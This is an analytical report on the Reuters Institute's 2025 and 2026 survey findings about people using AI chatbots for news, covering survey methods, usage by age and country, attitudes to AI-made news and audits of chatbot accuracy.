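# AI chatbots as news sources in the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025

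## How the 2025 report measured the use of AI chatbots for news

In an online survey of 48 countries and territories in early 2025, 7% of respondents said they had used an AI chatbot as a source of news in the previous week. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, the share was 15%. An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers typed or spoken questions in generated text. Both figures come from the *Digital News Report 2025* by Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published on 17 June 2025. The institute had never asked about chatbots as a news source before, so its survey has no earlier figures for comparison.

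The Reuters Institute, a research centre in Oxford University's Department of Politics and International Relations, has run the survey since 2012. The 2025 edition was the fourteenth. Nic Newman, a digital media consultant and senior research associate at the institute, led all fourteen. His co-authors in 2025 were Amy Ross Arguedas, Craig T. Robertson, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher. Jim Egan, a former chief executive of BBC World News, took over as first author in 2026.

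Publishers follow the report because it repeats many of the same questions every year in dozens of countries. YouGov, the polling company that carries out the survey, calls it the largest international comparative study of its kind. Publishers also have a financial interest in the answers, which cover trust, willingness to pay and the platforms that send readers to news sites. Some publishers help fund the work, and the 2025 sponsors included BBC News, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and the Reuters news agency. The main sponsor was the Google News Initiative, and Google's own AI products appear among the survey's answer options.

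### A quota sample from online panels

YouGov surveyed 97,055 people between mid-January and the end of February 2025. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each market (the institute's word for a country or territory), from exactly 2,000 in Ireland, Japan and Sweden to 2,092 in Croatia.

YouGov chose these people from those who had already signed up to take surveys for small rewards, rather than at random from the population. British respondents were offered 50 points for a survey of about 18 minutes. David Eastbury of YouGov described the process for the Reuters Institute (2018). The company recruits panel members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and records their age, gender, region and other details when they join. For a national survey, it invites only a group of members selected to match the country's make-up. The Reuters Institute noted in an earlier edition that YouGov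 has also used other firms' panels in some markets.

A quota is a target for the number of respondents from a particular group. If a fifth of a country's adults are over 65, the pollster wants about 400 of them in a sample of 2,000. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, YouGov set quotas for age, gender and region in every market. It also set quotas for education in all but five markets (Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru and Thailand) and for past vote in about a third. Weighting then corrects small differences between the sample and these targets. In Eastbury's example, men make up 48% of the electorate but half of a sample of 1,000, so YouGov counts the answers of 500 men as if they came from 480, and those of 500 women as if from 520.

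All this makes the sample resemble the population on the traits that YouGov counts. It does not make it a random sample, which is why the 7% comes without a margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) contains a useful definition of the alternative. For a probability-based panel, recruiters draw addresses or phone numbers at random from a database that covers most of the population, so they know the chance that each one had of selection. (They still don't know who will agree to join.) The ordinary margin of error relies on such known chances. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level, it is

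1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a share of 7%, the formula for the margin of sampling error gives about 1.1 percentage points either way with 2,000 people, and less than 0.2 with 97,055. But the formula requires a known chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a given adult would see a YouGov advert, sign up and answer this survey. For people without internet access the chance is zero, a problem that OPRE (2024), a US government research office, raises about opt-in panels generally. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US pollsters' professional body, calls it "misleading" to report a sampling margin for opt-in samples, in a passage that Langer (2026) quotes in *Opt-in Online Research*. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

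The *Digital News Report 2025* uses a rule of thumb instead of a margin of error. It does not treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful and generally leaves them out of the text, and it treats small changes over time the same way. The gap between 7% and 15% is well above that threshold. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported a rise from 7% to 10% a year later, a difference of 3 points, which is just above it. Figures for young people in a single market are much less reliable. The whole survey had 10,556 respondents aged 18 to 24, or about 220 per market, and even a truly random sample of 220 would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points around a figure of 15%.

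The figure for under-25s has another weakness. Because panels reward people for each survey, some members rush through as many as they can without answering truthfully. Pew Research Center calls them "bogus respondents" and reports that they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In its 2023 benchmarking study of American samples, the errors for those groups were on average nearly twice the error for the general population. Bogus answers distort estimates of rare behaviours most. For example, if 2 respondents in 100 ticked boxes at random, about one of them would tick the chatbot box, raising a true figure of 6% to nearly 7%.

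Screening out such respondents is difficult. Pew tested three screening methods for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), and one of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error because it removed valid cases. Pew's evidence is American and concerns opt-in samples in general. It is a reason to treat the 15% with caution, but it doesn't show whether the figure is wrong or by how much.

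### Two questions about chatbots

Two separate questions in the survey produced figures on chatbot use, and they are easy to confuse.

The 7% comes from question Q3. From a list of twelve kinds of source, including television bulletins, printed magazines and social media, respondents ticked every one they had used for news in the last week. In the British questionnaire, the new option read "Generative AI chatbots to get news such as ChatGPT, Gemini, or Perplexity". Anyone who ticked it counts as a weekly user of chatbots for news.

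A later question, Q10c, asked about named services. Respondents again ticked whatever they had used in the last week, this time "when using the internet for news". The British list mixed seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Snapchat My AI, Perplexity and Claude) with seven aggregators and news feeds, such as Apple News and Flipboard, which gather stories from many publishers. The finding that 4% used ChatGPT for news each week comes from Q10c. The other six chatbots each scored 1% or 2%, a difference too small to rank them under the two-point rule. The scores do not add up to the 7% because one person could tick several services.

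The Gemini option in Q10c was worded "Google Gemini (incl. AI overviews)". AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. A respondent could therefore tick this option after chatting with Gemini or after only reading a summary on a search page, and there is no way to tell which from the answer. Q3 names Gemini but does not mention AI Overviews.

Someone who types a question about an election into Google and reads the generated answer has no obvious box to tick in Q3. It has no box for search engines, although other questions do, including one about how people came across news stories online. This person might tick the chatbot box, a newspaper's website because the summary linked to one, or "none of these". Q10c has a suitable box, but to tick it people must know what an AI Overview is and have noticed that they were reading one. Newman and colleagues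 called Google's low score "perhaps surprising" given how prominent the summaries are. They suggested that many people may not have noticed the summaries, and that Google had been cautious about showing them for news searches. In 2026 the institute found that Google still disabled them for searches about breaking news but showed them for background questions on the same events.

The layout of Q10c probably made readers of AI Overviews harder to count. The Google News option came with an instruction to ignore any stories found on Google's main search results page, where AI Overviews appear. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, respondents who would use a search engine to check a doubtful story could say that they would look for "the summary of information at the top of the search page". Similar wording in Q10c would probably have caught more readers of AI Overviews, but it would also have caught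 readers of search summaries that no AI had written. The institute's online overview of the findings (2025) describes a related problem with Google Discover, the feed of stories on Android phones, because surveys struggle to count the users of a service that is embedded in something else.

Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as news. An early question defines it broadly, as "national, international, regional/local news and other topical events", but neither Q3 nor Q10c repeats the definition. Two people who both ask ChatGPT why petrol prices have risen, or to explain a story they first heard on the radio, could give different answers about whether they use it for news. Researchers have since held ten in-depth interviews in each of four countries for a separate study of the matter in late 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology* for the 2026 edition.

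A tick also doesn't show how much someone used a source. A person who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a person who used one for an hour every day. The questionnaire includes a follow-up on which newspapers, broadcasters and other offline brands people used on three days or more, but the only follow-up to Q3 is about which source was their main one.

People also forget small, routine acts, and some give the answer they think reflects well on them. The institute warns that self-reports can therefore overstate or understate real behaviour, and that its results will not always match data from web-tracking, which records the pages people visit. Unnoticed AI summaries lower the chatbot figure, careless box-ticking probably raises it, and faulty recall could do either, so no simple correction would make the figure accurate.

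### From 48 markets to one number

Online samples over-represent online habits and under-represent the habits of older and less affluent people, and the institute advises readers to treat the results as representative of the online population. YouGov has made a stronger claim. Eastbury wrote in 2018 that careful selection and weighting made the results representative of the whole country, including people without internet access. For chatbots, the institute's caution seems more justified. Weighting can correct the number of 70-year-olds in the sample, but those who fill in online surveys for points are probably more likely than others their age to have tried ChatGPT. The difference between the online population and the whole population is small in Denmark or Norway, where almost everyone is online, but according to the report only 56% of people in India use the internet, 39% in Nigeria and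 35% in Kenya.

In those three countries and South Africa, the samples represent younger English speakers, and YouGov restricted them to ages 18 to 50 in Kenya and Nigeria. The institute says the results should not be read as national figures, and in its *Country and market data 2025* (2025) it urges caution in comparing them with other markets. Newman and colleagues left Kenya and Nigeria out of a chart that plotted chatbot use against comfort with AI-made news, though the all-market total of 97,055 respondents includes both.

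Together, these four samples include 8,165 respondents, about 8% of the total. If all four matched India's figure of 18% and the true national figure in each were zero, the overall average of 7% would be only about 1.5 points too high. The 15% for under-25s could be distorted more, because markets with young samples supply more than their share of young respondents. In one of the report's charts on news avoidance, the Nigerian sample had 752 people under 35 and 310 aged 35 or over among those who avoid the news at least occasionally, while the British sample had 374 and 1,145. Part of the gap between 7% and 15% may therefore reflect where the young respondents live as well as their age.

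The average also gives every market roughly equal weight. Ireland, with 5.1 million people, and India, with 1,442 million, each contributed about 2,000 respondents. Europe supplied 52% of the sample but, by the report's population figures, has only about 15% of the combined population of the 48 markets. India supplied 2% of the sample and has more than a third of the population. The 7% therefore describes a typical market in a survey weighted towards Europe, not the share of all adults in these countries who use chatbots for news. Weighting by population would not fix this, because the result would then depend heavily on an Indian sample that does not represent India. The institute warned in 2018 that its all-country figures were "meant only to indicate overall tendencies".

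People who cite the number tend to leave out such qualifications. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested six chatbots on questions about fresh headlines, describes the 7% as a share of "news consumers" globally. The 7% is a share of everyone who took the survey. Until 2020 the institute excluded people who had not consumed any news in the past month, typically 2–3% of the starting sample, but since 2021 it has included them. The mistake about "news consumers" barely changes the number, and the word "globally" is more misleading.

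The survey design is better suited to tracking change than to measuring the level of use in a single year. For the 2026 edition, YouGov surveyed people in the same weeks of the year, again in 48 markets and with nearly the same quotas. Any bias in one year's figure is probably similar in the next, so a rise of several points between editions is better evidence than either figure alone.

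## Who used AI chatbots for news, and how use has changed since

In early 2025, weekly use of chatbots for news fell steeply with age, from 15% of respondents aged 18 to 24 to 3% of those aged 55 and over. The 3% figure comes from *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change*, a March 2026 Reuters Institute report that uses the same survey data. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a share of 12% for all under-35s when the findings came out. Together with the overall 7%, these figures imply roughly 10% for people aged 25 to 34 and about 7% for those aged 35 to 54, though rounding could shift the second estimate by a couple of points.

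Under-25s were the most likely to use chatbots for news, but most users were 25 or older. Of the 10,556 respondents under 25, 15% used chatbots for news, or about 1,580 people. Of all 97,055 respondents, 7% did, or about 6,800 people. Under-25s therefore made up about 23% of chatbot news users. This share is approximate because the institute weights its respondents and rounds its percentages. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 21% to 26%.

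Weekly use varied widely by country. Newman and colleagues reported 18% in India, 7% in the United States and 3% in the UK, which is about 370 Indian respondents and 60 British ones. The Indian sample skews young, so part of India's lead over the UK probably reflects age. India's figure is only 3 points above the figure for under-25s across all markets.

ChatGPT was the most popular service, at 4%. Google Gemini (whose survey option also covered AI Overviews) and Meta AI each reached 2%, while Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI and Claude each reached 1%.

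Chatbots were a minor source of news. In the United States, their weekly news audience was about half the size of the audience for news podcasts (15% of respondents), printed newspapers or magazines (14%) or radio news (13%). Across all markets, no more than 3% of any age group named chatbots as their main source of news, while 44% of under-25s named social media and video networks.

### Checking a doubtful story

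Newman and colleagues also asked people where they would check news they thought might be false. Respondents could give several answers, and 38% would go to a news outlet they trusted, 35% to an official source, 33% to a search engine, 25% to a fact-checking site and 14% to social media. Only 9% would use a chatbot. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely to do so than those aged 35 and over, but in every age group chatbots came well behind trusted news outlets and official sources.

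The 9% is slightly higher than the 7% who had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, but the question was hypothetical, so the 9% can include people who have never checked a story with a chatbot. A question in the 2026 survey came closer to measuring actual behaviour. Among people who used chatbots for news, 33% said they had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was, or about 3% of all respondents. According to the Reuters Institute, this use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

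### Growth between 2025 and 2026

A year after the first survey, weekly use had risen from 7% to 10%. It reached 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, but each of those groups gained only about 2 points, which the institute considers too small a change to be meaningful. The largest rise, of 4 points, was among people aged 25 to 34. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives 16% for all under-35s, which implies about 15% for the 25–34 group, so they had nearly caught up with the youngest group. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news.

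Growth was also uneven between countries. Use doubled in Spain, South Korea (to 14%) and Greece (to 12%). The institute found no increase in the United States, the UK, France or Germany, and the UK had the lowest figure of any market, at 4%. Most of the global rise came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe.

The institute relates this pattern to how people get their news. Chatbot use tends to be higher in countries where many people reach news through search engines, social media, aggregators and video platforms, and lower where they go directly to a newspaper's or broadcaster's site. This fits Britain well enough but the United States less well. More Americans got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television or news sites in 2025, but chatbot use there did not grow.

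The spread of AI in general does not explain which countries saw growth in the use of chatbots for news, either. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on surveys of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the United States in both 2024 and 2025. Weekly use of AI for any purpose roughly doubled in every country except the United States, where it rose from 31% to 36%. Yet the later *Digital News Report* found no rise in the use of chatbots for news in France or the UK. Other US figures also support this. The share of US adults who use chatbots at all rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to a summary by the aggregator Ground News of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

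### Keen news followers and what they ask

The institute sorts respondents by how often they get news and how interested they are in it into three groups: "news lovers", "daily briefers" and "casual users". In 2026, news lovers were 22% of all respondents but 38% of those who used chatbots for news. Among news lovers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who got news only once a day. Use was also above average among people on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news.

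The institute concludes that chatbot users are best understood as "power news consumers", which is a little too strong. News lovers are over-represented among chatbot users but make up only 38% of them. The description also fits poorly with the age figures. In 2025 only 35% of under-25s said they were very or extremely interested in news, compared with 52% of people aged 55 and over, yet under-25s were five times as likely to use chatbots for news. There are probably two overlapping groups: young people who use chatbots for most things, and keen news followers of any age who are adding one more source.

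Part of the pattern may come from the survey itself. Someone who uses a dozen sources has more boxes to tick than someone who watches one bulletin, and careless respondents who tick boxes freely would also appear to use many sources. Still, keen news followers say they particularly value using chatbots to combine stories from several outlets in one answer, get more explanation and translate foreign reports, which makes sense for people who already read a lot.

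In the 45 markets where the institute asked what people used chatbots for, 42% of those who used them for news asked follow-up questions about it, the most common use. To get the latest news, 35% used chatbots, while 34% used them to summarise news and 30% to make a story easier to understand. Only about 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, so about 4% of everyone surveyed asked follow-up questions and between 3% and 4% looked for the latest news.

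Many of these uses begin with a story the person has already come across. Someone might hear on the radio that a central bank has raised interest rates, then ask ChatGPT what that means for a fixed-rate mortgage. The reasons people gave are consistent with this: 42% wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said AI was faster than other ways of getting news, while only 24% said a chatbot was the first place they went for most things.

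Follow-up questions ranked first in 33 of the 45 markets. Getting the latest news came first in South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to aggregators. Summaries came first in Canada and the UK, and making news easier to understand came first in Austria. Some of these rankings are based on very few people. The British sample had only about 80 chatbot news users, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points around a figure of 40%. South Korea had around 280, so its ranking is more reliable.

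### How other surveys compare

The *Generative AI and news report 2025* is the closest comparison, because YouGov collected the data in much the same way. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the six countries between 5 June and 15 July 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning. In the previous week, 6% had used generative AI to get news, up from 3% in 2024, and 34% had used it for any purpose, so fewer than one in five weekly users had used it for news.

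The 6% is close to the 7% from the 48-market survey, but the age gap is much narrower: 8% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI for news, against 5% of those aged 55 and over. The choice of countries probably explains some of the difference. A disproportionate share of the larger survey's young respondents came from countries such as Nigeria, and the six-country survey included no market in Africa or South Asia.

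Question wording probably matters too. The *Digital News Report* questionnaire lists chatbots among sources of news, whereas the six-country survey listed news among many uses of AI, such as answering factual questions (11% weekly) and making images (9%). A student who asked ChatGPT why a government had fallen could reasonably count that as a factual question rather than news.

In the six countries, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used AI in the previous week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Dividing the news figures by these shares suggests that about 14% of the younger AI users got news from it, compared with about 25% of the older ones. Young people's higher use of AI for news therefore came entirely from their higher use of AI in general.

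Younger users were also more likely to ask AI for help understanding a story. Among people who got news from AI, 48% of those aged 18 to 24 had done this, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. Older users were more likely to stick to the latest headlines. Across all ages, 54% used AI for the latest news, compared with 35% in the 2026 survey of 45 markets. The different countries surveyed and the gap of about seven months may both have contributed to this difference. The 54% figure is also not very precise, because the six-country sample included only about 700 people who got news from AI.

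Pew Research Center's surveys cover only the United States, but they are a useful check because Pew recruits its panel at random. Its *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,153 adults conducted from 18 to 24 August 2025. In that survey, 2% said they often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

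| Source | Survey dates | Respondents | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues | January–February 2025 | 97,055 in 48 markets | Used a chatbot as a source of news in the last week | 7% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 edition | January–February 2026 | 97,520 in 48 markets | Used a chatbot as a source of news in the last week | 10% |
| Reuters Institute, six countries | June–July 2025 | About 12,000 | Used generative AI to get news in the last week | 6% |
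| Pew Research Center | August 2025 | 5,153 US adults | Often or sometimes get news from chatbots | 9% |

Pew's question has no time frame, so its answers do not translate directly into weekly use. People who "rarely" get news from a chatbot would usually have to answer no to a question about the last week, and people who "sometimes" do could answer either way. Pew's figure for American users is 25% if rare use counts and 9% if it does not. The 9% is the more natural comparison with the 7% that Newman and colleagues found in the United States. Because a random panel and an opt-in panel produced such similar figures, it is less likely that careless respondents greatly inflated the 7%, but this comparison is not evidence about other countries.

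Chatbots seem even less important for breaking news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew poll in which only 1% of US adults turned first to a chatbot for information about a breaking news event, compared with 36% who turned to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. This fits with the popularity of follow-up questions, since people can learn of an event elsewhere and then use a chatbot to understand it. The 1% excludes people who turned first to a search engine and may have read an AI-generated summary there.

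### What logged conversations can add

Records of real conversations don't rely on users' memories. *ShareChat* (2025) is a collection of conversations that users of five chatbots had made public, sorted by type of request. Seeking information was the largest category for ChatGPT (34%), Gemini (38%), Grok (43%) and Perplexity (63%). This is broadly consistent with the six-country survey, where getting information was the most common use of AI, at 24% of respondents each week. But the category ranges from train times to medical symptoms and has no separate count for news, so it can't be used to check the survey figures on news. The conversations people choose to share may also differ from those they keep private.

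Even logs that did identify news would measure its share of requests, while the surveys measure the share of people who use chatbots for news. Someone who sends a chatbot 50 requests in a week, including one about an election, counts fully towards the 10% who use chatbots for news, but only 2% of that person's requests concern news. News could therefore make up a very small share of the logs even if the self-reports were accurate. To test the surveys directly, researchers would need to follow the same people's conversations for a week, decide which requests were about news, and compare the result with what those people remembered.

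## What people think of AI summaries, personalised news and news made by AI

More people are interested in AI features for news than use chatbots to get it. Newman and colleagues told respondents that the news industry was considering using AI to adapt news to individual needs, and asked which of eight options they would be interested in using. Fewer than 30% of respondents chose any one option, but 66% chose at least one. The other 34% chose none or didn't know.

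| AI feature | What it changes | Share interested |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summaries of articles | Format | 27% |
| Translation into the reader's language | Format | 24% |
| Recommendations or alerts based on interests | Selection | 21% |
| A homepage customised to interests | Selection | 21% |
| A chatbot that answers questions about the news | Neither | 18% |
| Articles adapted to different reading levels | Format | 17% |
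| Text turned into audio, or audio into text | Format | 15% |
| Text turned into video, or video into text | Format | 14% |

These figures show how many people said they would be interested in each feature, not how many already use it. Amy Ross Arguedas warns in the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) that interest may not lead to use, and that some respondents may not have understood what each option would look like in practice.

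The institute distinguishes between personalising which stories someone sees (selection) and personalising the form a story takes (format). A homepage that opens with football for a football fan is an example of selection, and an article read aloud for a commuter is an example of format. Summaries and translation drew more interest than selection, but the other three format options scored lower than both selection options. The five format options average 19%, compared with 21% for selection, so Newman and colleagues' conclusion that people are more interested in format than in selection does not hold for format options in general.

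Interest in a customised homepage barely changes with age, from 22% of people aged 18 to 24 to 19% of those aged 55 and over. The age gap is much wider for a news chatbot (27% and 12%) and for articles adapted to different reading levels (24% and 12%).

Preferences also vary by country. Translation is often the most popular option in smaller European countries with distinctive languages, such as Finland and Hungary. Adapting articles to different reading levels comes first in India and ranks in the top three in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. The Reuters Institute links this to lower literacy, but that explanation doesn't fit its samples in India, Kenya and Nigeria very well, because they are young and English-speaking. These respondents may have wanted simpler English, or the result may reflect their age, since this option appeals more to young people.

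### Why people are less comfortable when software selects their news

In 27 markets, the institute asked how comfortable people were with websites and apps that automatically select content based on their previous preferences. For news, 49% were comfortable and 18% uncomfortable. Comfort was higher for weather (63%), music (57%) and online television and films (55%), about the same for sport (50%) and lower for social media and video feeds (43%). These figures exclude people who answered "don't know" or did not use the service.

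Ross Arguedas suggests that news differs from music and weather because an important story can be about almost any topic. Someone who only listens to jazz loses little by missing a new country album, and a weather app needs only its user's location. Past preferences are a poor guide to what news someone needs, because a person who has never clicked on a story about pensions may still need to know that the pension age is going up.

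She concludes that audiences are "broadly sceptical" about personalised news in ways they are not about other parts of digital life. That seems too strong, because comfortable respondents outnumbered uncomfortable ones by almost three to one, and news scored only one point below sport.

The institute also collected written comments in some countries. Supporters of automatic selection said it gave them more relevant news and saved them time. Some thought it was less biased than a human editor. Others said it widened their reading, and one British woman mentioned "articles that I wouldn't have seen myself that are relevant". Opponents worried about missing important stories, manipulation and loss of privacy. Some wanted to choose for themselves, including a man in Argentina who wrote, "I don't like news to be imposed on or chosen for me." Others, such as an American woman who wrote "The algorithm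 is always wrong about me", thought the technology did a bad job.

Several of these reasons conflict. A more accurate algorithm would satisfy the American woman but probably make things worse for someone who fears seeing only what already interests them. A publisher could respond to that fear by keeping the day's main stories prominent for everyone, as Ross Arguedas suggests.

The comments show what kinds of reasons people have but not how common each reason is, because the institute published only a handful of quotations, without counts. All four supporters quoted were under 50, while six of the seven opponents were over 50. That could reflect a real difference between age groups or just which comments the author chose.

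### Comfort with news made by AI

Newman and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were with news made using AI. In the United States, 19% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 38% with news made mostly by people with some help from AI. The European figures were 15% and 30%.

The institute sees more scepticism in Europe than in the United States. However, more Americans than Europeans were uncomfortable with news made mostly by AI (53% compared with 46%), because fewer Americans were neutral or unsure. American opinion is more divided, but not clearly more favourable.

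Differences between individual countries are much larger. Comfort with news made mostly by AI was highest in India (44%), Thailand (39%), Indonesia (37%) and South Africa (34%). It was 11% in the UK, 10% in Belgium, Denmark and Finland, and 9% in Croatia. Younger people are more comfortable everywhere, so the young samples in India and South Africa probably account for part of their lead.

Respondents also said how they expected news made mostly by AI to compare with news made entirely by a human journalist. The net score for each quality is the share who expected AI-made news to have more of it minus the share who expected it to have less.

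| Quality | Net score |
|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +29 |
| Up to date | +16 |
| Easier to understand | +7 |
| Unbiased | −1 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Accurate | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −18 |

The trustworthiness score is 10 points lower than the accuracy score, so some people seem to distrust AI-made news for reasons other than factual mistakes. Net scores don't show how divided people are. A score of −8 could mean that 10% expect more accuracy and 18% expect less, or that 40% expect more and 48% expect less.

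The Digital News Report 2025 is inconsistent about how many markets these averages cover. The number is 37 in the chart's title and 31 in its base note, but 27 of the 48 markets remain after removing the countries listed as excluded. The true number is probably 27, because the chart has 54,638 respondents, or about 2,000 for each of 27 markets. The excluded countries include Thailand and Indonesia, where comfort is high, so the scores for all 48 markets might have been somewhat less negative.

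### Does using chatbots make people trust them?

In countries where people are more comfortable with AI-made news, people also tend to use chatbots for news more. India is high on both measures, and the UK is low on both. This correlation doesn't show which causes which. People who are comfortable with AI may be more willing to try a chatbot, or a good experience with one may make people more comfortable. A younger sample or more favourable media coverage of technology could also increase both. And because the comparison is between countries, it doesn't show that the Indians who use chatbots are the ones who are comfortable with AI-made news.

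In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of all respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. If the users are the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, most people who trust chatbot news don't use it, because about 4% of all respondents both use and trust it, while about 15% trust it without using it.

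The gap between 44% and 17% still doesn't show that using chatbots builds trust. Someone who stopped using a chatbot after catching a mistake would count as a non-user, which would raise the average trust among the remaining users. More than half of users also did not say they trusted what they got.

Across markets, trust and use were much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. The institute says this is because people usually consult a chatbot deliberately, whereas they often come across news on social media while doing something else. This seems plausible, and it would mean that trust matters more to whether people start using chatbots for news.

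*Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that 12% of people in a later Reuters Institute study were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same as in 2024. The use of AI for news grew by a few percentage points over that period, with no obvious effect on how comfortable the public was. But even if every new user had become comfortable, the overall figure would have risen only slightly.

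### Testing the doubts about accuracy

Audits of chatbots can only partly show whether people are right to expect less accuracy from AI-made news. The net scores are about AI-made news with some human oversight, while the audits mostly test chatbots that answer without an editor.

One of the largest studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant that was not in its source.

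They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. In one case, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and linked to a video that contained none of the information in its answer.

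The 20% figure is the closest to the public's worry about accuracy, because the 45% figure also counts answers that may have been correct but had a missing or wrong source. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

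The study's design may have made the assistants look somewhat worse than they are in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people would add this, and it gave the assistants another way to get their sources wrong. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for audiences. They graded only AI answers, so the study can't show whether these were less accurate than human journalism, which is the comparison survey respondents had to make.

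In the BBC's part of the research, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the full study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the 2025 error rates.

Chatbots have scored better for accuracy in more recent tests, although these were different kinds of test. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, researchers used an AI model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in February 2026, and put them to six chatbots. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. The best was a version of Gemini, at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85%. The best systems did 11–13% worse when they had to answer without a list of options,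 which is closer to how people use them.

The same researchers found that accuracy in Hindi was only 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages, and that the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when they answered in Hindi. People who ask in Hindi may therefore get some of the least accurate answers, even though India is the country most comfortable with AI-made news. When the researchers added a false detail to a question, as people often do by mistake when they half-remember a story, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot.

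Chatbots may also misinform people who ask them whether a rumour is true. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and the models repeated misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published articles about the claims.

Summaries are the AI feature that most interests the public, and summarising an article is easier than finding the right one. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of AI web browsers, found that the original article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. An AI model graded the summaries, with human checks. Public doubts about accuracy therefore seem more justified for chatbots that search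 for an answer than for tools that summarise a given article.

The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Both shares are much higher than the 11% in Britain who were comfortable with news made mostly by AI. People may see summarising as a routine task but think reporting needs judgement.

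In the same BBC research, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Because respondents were predicting their own behaviour, a better test would be an experiment that randomly gave readers either a correct or a flawed summary, with or without an AI label, and then measured their trust in the publisher.

### Publishers' tools and the people who avoid news

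Publishers have been keener on some of these features than their audiences are. In a separate Reuters Institute survey of media leaders, 75% planned to convert text to audio (or the reverse) in 2025, a feature that interested 15% of the public, and 70% planned to summarise articles, which interested 27%. A cheap feature can still be worth offering if only 15% of readers want it, and the gap suggests that publishers chose audio partly because it was easy.

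By mid-2025, several publishers already offered AI summaries, chatbots or AI-written stories. *The Independent*'s Bulletin, a service aimed at younger readers, uses Google's Gemini to turn regular stories into five to ten bullet points, with journalists overseeing the results. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* puts AI-made "quick versions" above its full articles. The *Financial Times* and *The Washington Post* have chatbots that answer questions from their own archives. At the German tabloid Express.de, an AI bot called Klara Indernach has written more than 1,500 stories, which account for 10% of the stories people read there. Readers who say they are uncomfortable with AI-made news may still read it, either because they don't mind in practice or because they haven't noticed that AI wrote it.

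Some publishers hope that personalisation will also win back people who avoid the news. In 2025, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often did so. The BBC sees personalisation as one way to reach them, and has announced a department that will use AI to tailor its journalism. But according to Ross Arguedas, interest in AI personalisation is considerably lower among people who often avoid the news and those least interested in it, so the most likely users of these tools are people who already follow the news.

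The main exception is people who avoid news because they find it hard to understand. They are more interested than other avoiders in every option, especially articles adapted to different reading levels. But they make up only 9% of those who avoid news at least occasionally, or about 6% of all respondents.

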